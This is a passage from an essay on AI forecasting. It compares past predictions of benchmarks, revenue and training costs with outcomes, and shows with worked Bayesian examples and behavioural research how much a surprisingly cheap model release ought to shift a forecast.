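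Revenue is a large exception to the pattern. The AI Digest respondents underestimated it by almost half. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Use at work also grew faster than most of the expert panel expected. AI assisted 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the expected 4 per cent. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

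A better division may be between AI that helps people and AI that replaces them. Customers will pay for a model that drafts code for a person to check, and revenue from such models has beaten forecasts. Driverless cars and weddings planned without a human planner need AI that is reliable on its own, and both have come later than forecast. This division fits the cases above, but the explanation came after the fact, and nobody has tested it on new forecasts.

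The sample is also weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. The same advances in language models drove all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the olympiad medal had guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 1 in 43, which is still a bad miss but not an absurd one. MATH and MMLU also appear in two of the exercises, and the benchmark results all come from a few years in which language models improved very quickly. Similar forecasts about driving or robotics in the 2010s would probably have overestimated progress.

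The evidence for overestimates is even weaker, because people remember and collect failed promises. The tournament provides a little support from outside AI. Its forecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. These errors fit a general tendency to expect new physical technology too soon. For AI, underestimates of benchmark results since 2021 are well documented, while overestimates of real-world effects are a plausible pattern with important exceptions.

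### Did anyone forecast cheaper models?

The closest thing to an advance forecast of cheaper models comes from the 2022 tournament, where participants predicted how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists their forecasts alongside Epoch AI's estimates, in powers of ten per year. The table converts these figures into yearly factors and into the time a tenfold reduction would take.

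| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 5 to 11 years |
| Domain experts | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 4 to 7 years |
| Epoch AI | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.5 to 5 years |

The more recent range of 2 to 6 times a year, used in an earlier section, lies entirely above both groups' forecasts. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have been very surprised by how little V3 cost to train. These figures don't translate directly into the price of a token, which also depends on hardware, margins and the cost of serving. On hardware, the Metaculus crowd was instead too optimistic on its questions about computing power, which included how much computation a dollar would buy.

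The tournament's participants also greatly underestimated how much developers would spend. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. That forecast implied spending growth of less than 20 per cent a year, but training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The participants therefore failed to foresee both that a given ability would become cheaper to produce and that developers would spend much more on the best models.

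The published results of these exercises include no forecast of the price of a fixed capability, or of a company offering a near-frontier model at a small fraction of the going price. Before R1, forecasters also lacked the obvious tool for making such forecasts, because Epoch AI did not publish its price trends until March 2025. A month after V3's release, Amodei claimed that the model was an expected point on the cost curve. He may well have expected it, but he had not published a forecast that anyone could score.

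## How much should a surprise change a forecast?

A single cheap release should usually change a forecast only modestly. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely the release would be if progress had sped up than if it had not. People who don't know how fast prices were already falling tend to overestimate that difference. The best-supported lesson forecasters have drawn from past surprises is to start from measured trends, though much of the evidence for it comes from outside AI. The evidence for most of the other lessons is indirect.

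### Updating with Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance that AI prices have begun to fall faster than before. A developer then makes a very cheap release. The forecaster thinks such a release had a 90 per cent chance of appearing this year on a faster trend and a 60 per cent chance on the old one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

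(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27.

A second forecaster also starts at 20 per cent, but thinks such a release had only a 5 per cent chance on the old trend. The same formula gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04) = 0.82.

Both forecasters have done the arithmetic correctly and disagree only about how fast prices were falling before the release. If prices were already falling 50-fold a year, the second forecaster probably thinks the trend changed only because they didn't know what it was.

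The calculation is simpler in odds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. The release multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for the first forecaster and by 0.9/0.05 = 18 for the second. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Someone who can't choose between 60 and 5 per cent should average them before applying the rule, which gives a forecast of 41 per cent. That is below the midpoint of the two forecasters' results, because the release is also evidence that such releases were common all along.

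A forecaster can also arrive at a figure of 5 per cent by using the chance for one model when the chance for a whole year is needed. Suppose developers release 18 notable models a year, and on the old trend each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being this cheap. The chance that at least one is this cheap is 1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or 60 per cent. A forecaster who hears only about the year's most surprising model should use the 60 per cent. Comparing 5 per cent for one model with 90 per cent for a whole year gives a ratio of 18 instead of 1.5, which makes the evidence look 12 times stronger than it is.

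Forecasters should also update when nothing happens. A year without a very cheap release has a 10 per cent chance if the faster trend holds and a 40 per cent chance if the old one does, so after such a year the first forecaster should lower the probability of the faster trend from 20 per cent to 6. The quiet year is stronger evidence than the release, but it gets no news coverage. If such a release is equally likely at any time of year, the forecaster should lower the probability to 15 per cent after one quiet quarter.

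### Do people overreact or underreact?

People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, asked 500 people to judge whether a card came from a deck with more spades or one with more diamonds. People overreacted when the card should have multiplied the odds by less than 1.5, and underreacted when it should have multiplied them by 2 or more. They treated the weakest cards as twice as informative as they were. Betting on about 260,000 sporting events showed a similar pattern, with odds moving too much early on, when news is weak evidence of the result, and too little near the end.

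Augenblick and his co-authors suggest this happens because people know which way the evidence points but not how strong it is, so they assume it is moderately strong. Forecasters face the same difficulty with a cheap release. The first forecaster's ratio of 1.5 is at the edge of the range where people overreact, and an ordinary release on the old trend would be well inside that range. But if the ratio were 18, most people would probably react too little.

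Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people notice that a process has changed. Participants watched a computer draw balls from a mostly red bin, knowing that it might switch to a mostly blue one. Suppose the first bin is 60 per cent red, the second is 40 per cent red, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a switch before each draw. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched is 3 per cent. If the bins were 90 and 10 per cent red and the chance of a switch were 10 per cent, that probability would be 50 per cent.

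Participants paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these background facts. They were most likely to overreact when switches were rare and the bins similar, and to underreact when switches were common and the bins very different. A later experiment, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found that people overestimate the chance of a change when it is low and underestimate it when it is high.

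The price of one AI model is a noisy signal because prices fall in uneven steps. If real changes in the trend are also rare, forecasters are at greater risk of overreacting to a surprising price than of underreacting. The jump from 7 to 50 per cent on the mathematics benchmark MATH in 2022 was a much clearer signal, so the greater risk was dismissing it.

People's reactions to evidence also depend on what they are asked to estimate. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same evidence for two tasks. Participants underreacted when judging the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting what would happen next. One remedy is to calculate the forecast from the judgement of the underlying state. Suppose prices fall 10-fold a year on the old trend and 20-fold on a faster one. A forecaster who gives the faster trend a 20 per cent probability,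 and averages the two on a logarithmic scale, expects an 11.5-fold fall. Raising that probability to 27 per cent increases the forecast only to 12.1-fold, while raising it to 82 per cent increases it to 17.6-fold.

Several weak signals can together justify a large change in a forecast. Piccione and Rubinstein show in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people underestimate the combined strength of two weak signals of a rare event. If an event has a 2 per cent chance and each signal multiplies the odds by 7, one signal raises the chance to 12.5 per cent and two raise it to 50 per cent. This holds only if the signals are independent, so two cheap models that use the same published method should count for little more than one.

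### How the best forecasters update

Superforecasters change their forecasts often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a four-year tournament with nearly 500 questions about world events. On average, ordinary participants made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11 points. Participants who often re-entered the same number were less accurate, so merely revisiting a question did not help.

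Small changes were largely a sign of a good first forecast, which left less to correct. When the researchers shrank everyone's changes by 30 per cent in a simulation, errors rose by up to 4 per cent. Making the changes 20 to 30 per cent larger reduced errors by only 0.3 per cent, so forecasters had reacted slightly too little on average. An hour of training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. It made their changes smaller and their forecasts more accurate, so the benefit seems to come from better first forecasts.

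On Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives similar advice about weak contrary evidence: "Just shift downward a little, and wait for more evidence." But Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few large pieces, as in drug trials. Major AI releases often provide information this way. A forecaster who knows the trend well should be willing to change a forecast substantially when a result falls far outside that trend.

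### Trends before intuition

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* draws this lesson from the survey's worst benchmark miss, on the hacking test Cybench. Some respondents argued that the test looked hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

The strongest evidence for relying on trends comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts against costs in 2019. The ranges forecast by statistical models contained the actual costs more often than experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. A simple trend rule also beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament described in the previous section.

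Experts can still help where there is little data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers ask experts how complex a technology is and how much customisation it needs, rather than what it will cost, and then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the predicted ranges overlapped 83 to 100 per cent with actual costs.

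The main objection is that a forecaster can choose the trend. As an earlier section showed, AlphaFold 2 was ten years early or one year early depending on when the trend starts. The choice of model also matters. *The structure of technological learning* found that reasonable models of the cost of making hydrogen from water gave quite different projections even when they assumed the same rate of learning, because they made different assumptions about whether experience in one region or with one design lowers costs elsewhere.

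AI forecasts have the same weakness. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measure. A forecaster can limit this problem by trying several starting dates and measures and treating the spread between the answers as part of the uncertainty.

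### Wider ranges and new methods

In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), one reader argued that the 2021 forecasts for MATH should have had a much longer upper tail. Researchers had tried only a few models on the benchmark, so the low early scores were weak evidence of what was possible. The reader thought even a score of 80 per cent within a year deserved more than a 5 per cent chance, but acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight.

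Research on other technologies supports wider ranges. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident and that results fall outside their ranges too often. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than statistical models did.

Widening a forecast can make it less accurate. Raising the probability of an extreme result from 2 to 10 per cent improves the average Brier score only if such results happen more than 6 per cent of the time. Widening only the upper tail assumes that any surprise will be a higher result than expected, which was not true of every benchmark in 2022.

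The same reader pointed out that the early MATH results did not use two methods that later became standard. In one, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the other, it answers several times and chooses the most common result. A forecast based only on larger models would have missed both. Steinhardt's much closer forecasts for 2023 allowed for new methods, but that may not fully explain why they were closer, because he had also just seen the earlier forecasts fail.

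Forecasters who extend a trend and then add an allowance for new methods may count the effect of new methods twice, because it is already part of the past trend. The allowance makes sense when the trend covers a period with only one method, as it did for MATH in 2021, but not for a price series that already includes many technical improvements.

### Repeated misses in one direction

After the 2022 results, another reader of Steinhardt's post asked whether to bet against the forecasters even more aggressively. That is reasonable if their errors have a lasting cause, and energy forecasts suggest that some forecasting errors do. *Clean technology cost projections* cites studies showing that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, even the statistical models underestimated progress in almost every technology.

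But errors that share a cause are not independent. Meng and colleagues thought that policies and market forces had probably changed the whole energy sector. A researcher on the project, quoted in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, cautioned that the study covered only one period and a group of related technologies. The AI forecasts in the previous section have the same limitation.

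A partial correction allows for this. If a forecaster's average miss is *m* over *n* independent occasions, a simple statistical model recommends shifting the next forecast by

*m* × *n*/(*n* + *k*),

where *k* is large if individual errors are mostly luck and small if they mostly reflect bias. With *k* = 2, the forecaster corrects for a third of one miss but two thirds of the average of four.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how this might work. By early March, ten months before her software predictions were due, she had found them much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence. By August she had found a speed-up of 30 to 50 per cent. If that counts as one observation, because the results are related, and *k* is 2, she should expect the next milestones about 10 to 17 per cent sooner than she otherwise would. She also wrote there that she did not think she should mechanically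 raise her probabilities for more extreme events.

Forecasters who fully correct for a past surprise can overshoot. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted too high a score on the software test SWE-bench Verified because they reasoned that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing.

People also remember surprises better than forecasts that came true. The reader who wanted a longer upper tail mentioned Lambada, a language test on which scores rose from 7 to 49 per cent within a year, because it was the example that came to mind. The same reader suggested plotting progress on many benchmarks. That would be a fairer basis for correcting forecasts, because it would include benchmarks on which scores barely changed.

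### Separate forecasts, written in advance

A forecast of capability can't replace a forecast of use or price. On use, Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey found that respondents predicted benchmark results much more accurately than revenue. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on real-world effects, because forecasters had less to extrapolate from in that area.

Separating a forecast into parts also shows which assumption matters most. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He treated 1.04 times normal speed as roughly a lower bound, while the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's employees was 4 times. Those speeds are gains of 0.04 and 3, a 75-fold difference. If the gain doubles every five months, that difference moves any later milestone by 31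 months. The disagreement about how much AI speeds up programmers today therefore matters far more to the forecast than the price of the latest model.

Price, capability and use affect one another, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will get the combined uncertainty wrong. For example, lower prices increase use, and demand for better models can raise spending on training. No one has directly tested whether separating the three makes AI forecasts more accurate.

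Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to publish their forecasts before the next round of results, so that others could check whether they really had been less surprised. Similarly, writing down in advance what would change one's mind stops people from deciding afterwards that a release was predictable or revolutionary, though it doesn't remove every argument. Cotra had predicted that AI would probably not write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal in 2026. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she judged the prediction beaten in spirit, although several people doubted that AI could explain the results well enough to publish them.

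### Judging the next cheap release

Before a model is released, a forecaster should record the current price trend, the last comparable offer, and the chance of a very cheap release this year, both if the current trend continues and if prices fall faster. The table lists what to check after the release.

| Question | First week | First quarter | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a lower price arrive early? | Cost per task compared with the last similar model | Whether the price lasts after promotions end and other hosts can match it | Whether prices for several levels of ability fell faster than before |
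| Did the frontier advance? | Score compared with the best model at any price | Private tests, and whether leading developers adopt the method | Whether the best scores rose faster than before |
| Did use grow? | Very little, because early traffic includes curiosity and switching | Total tokens compared with their earlier growth | Share of firms using AI, and how much work they give it |
| Did rivals or governments respond? | Announcements, compared with plans they had already made | Price cuts on similar models, and new rules | Training budgets, time between releases, and safety commitments |

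In the first week, the forecaster can put the price into the formula from the first section, using at least two plausible rates of decline. A lead of up to about seven months, like Claude 3 Haiku's, is ordinary and should hardly change the forecast. A longer lead is a reason to look for special causes, such as a subsidy or an overpriced competitor.

The first quarter can show whether the low price will last, but not whether prices will keep falling faster. After three months, a model's price is 56 per cent of where it started if prices fall 10-fold a year, and 47 per cent if they fall 20-fold. One new model can easily hide that difference, as Haiku's twelvefold price cut would have done. After a year the figures are 10 and 5 per cent, and the difference should be easier to see across several levels of ability.

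If the price drops once and then returns to its old rate of decline, forecasters should move their price forecasts earlier by as much time as the drop was ahead of trend, and keep the rate the same. They should change their forecasts of more capable AI only if the capability frontier or spending on training also departs from its trend. Before changing forecasts of use, they should wait for figures on total use, not just use of the new model.
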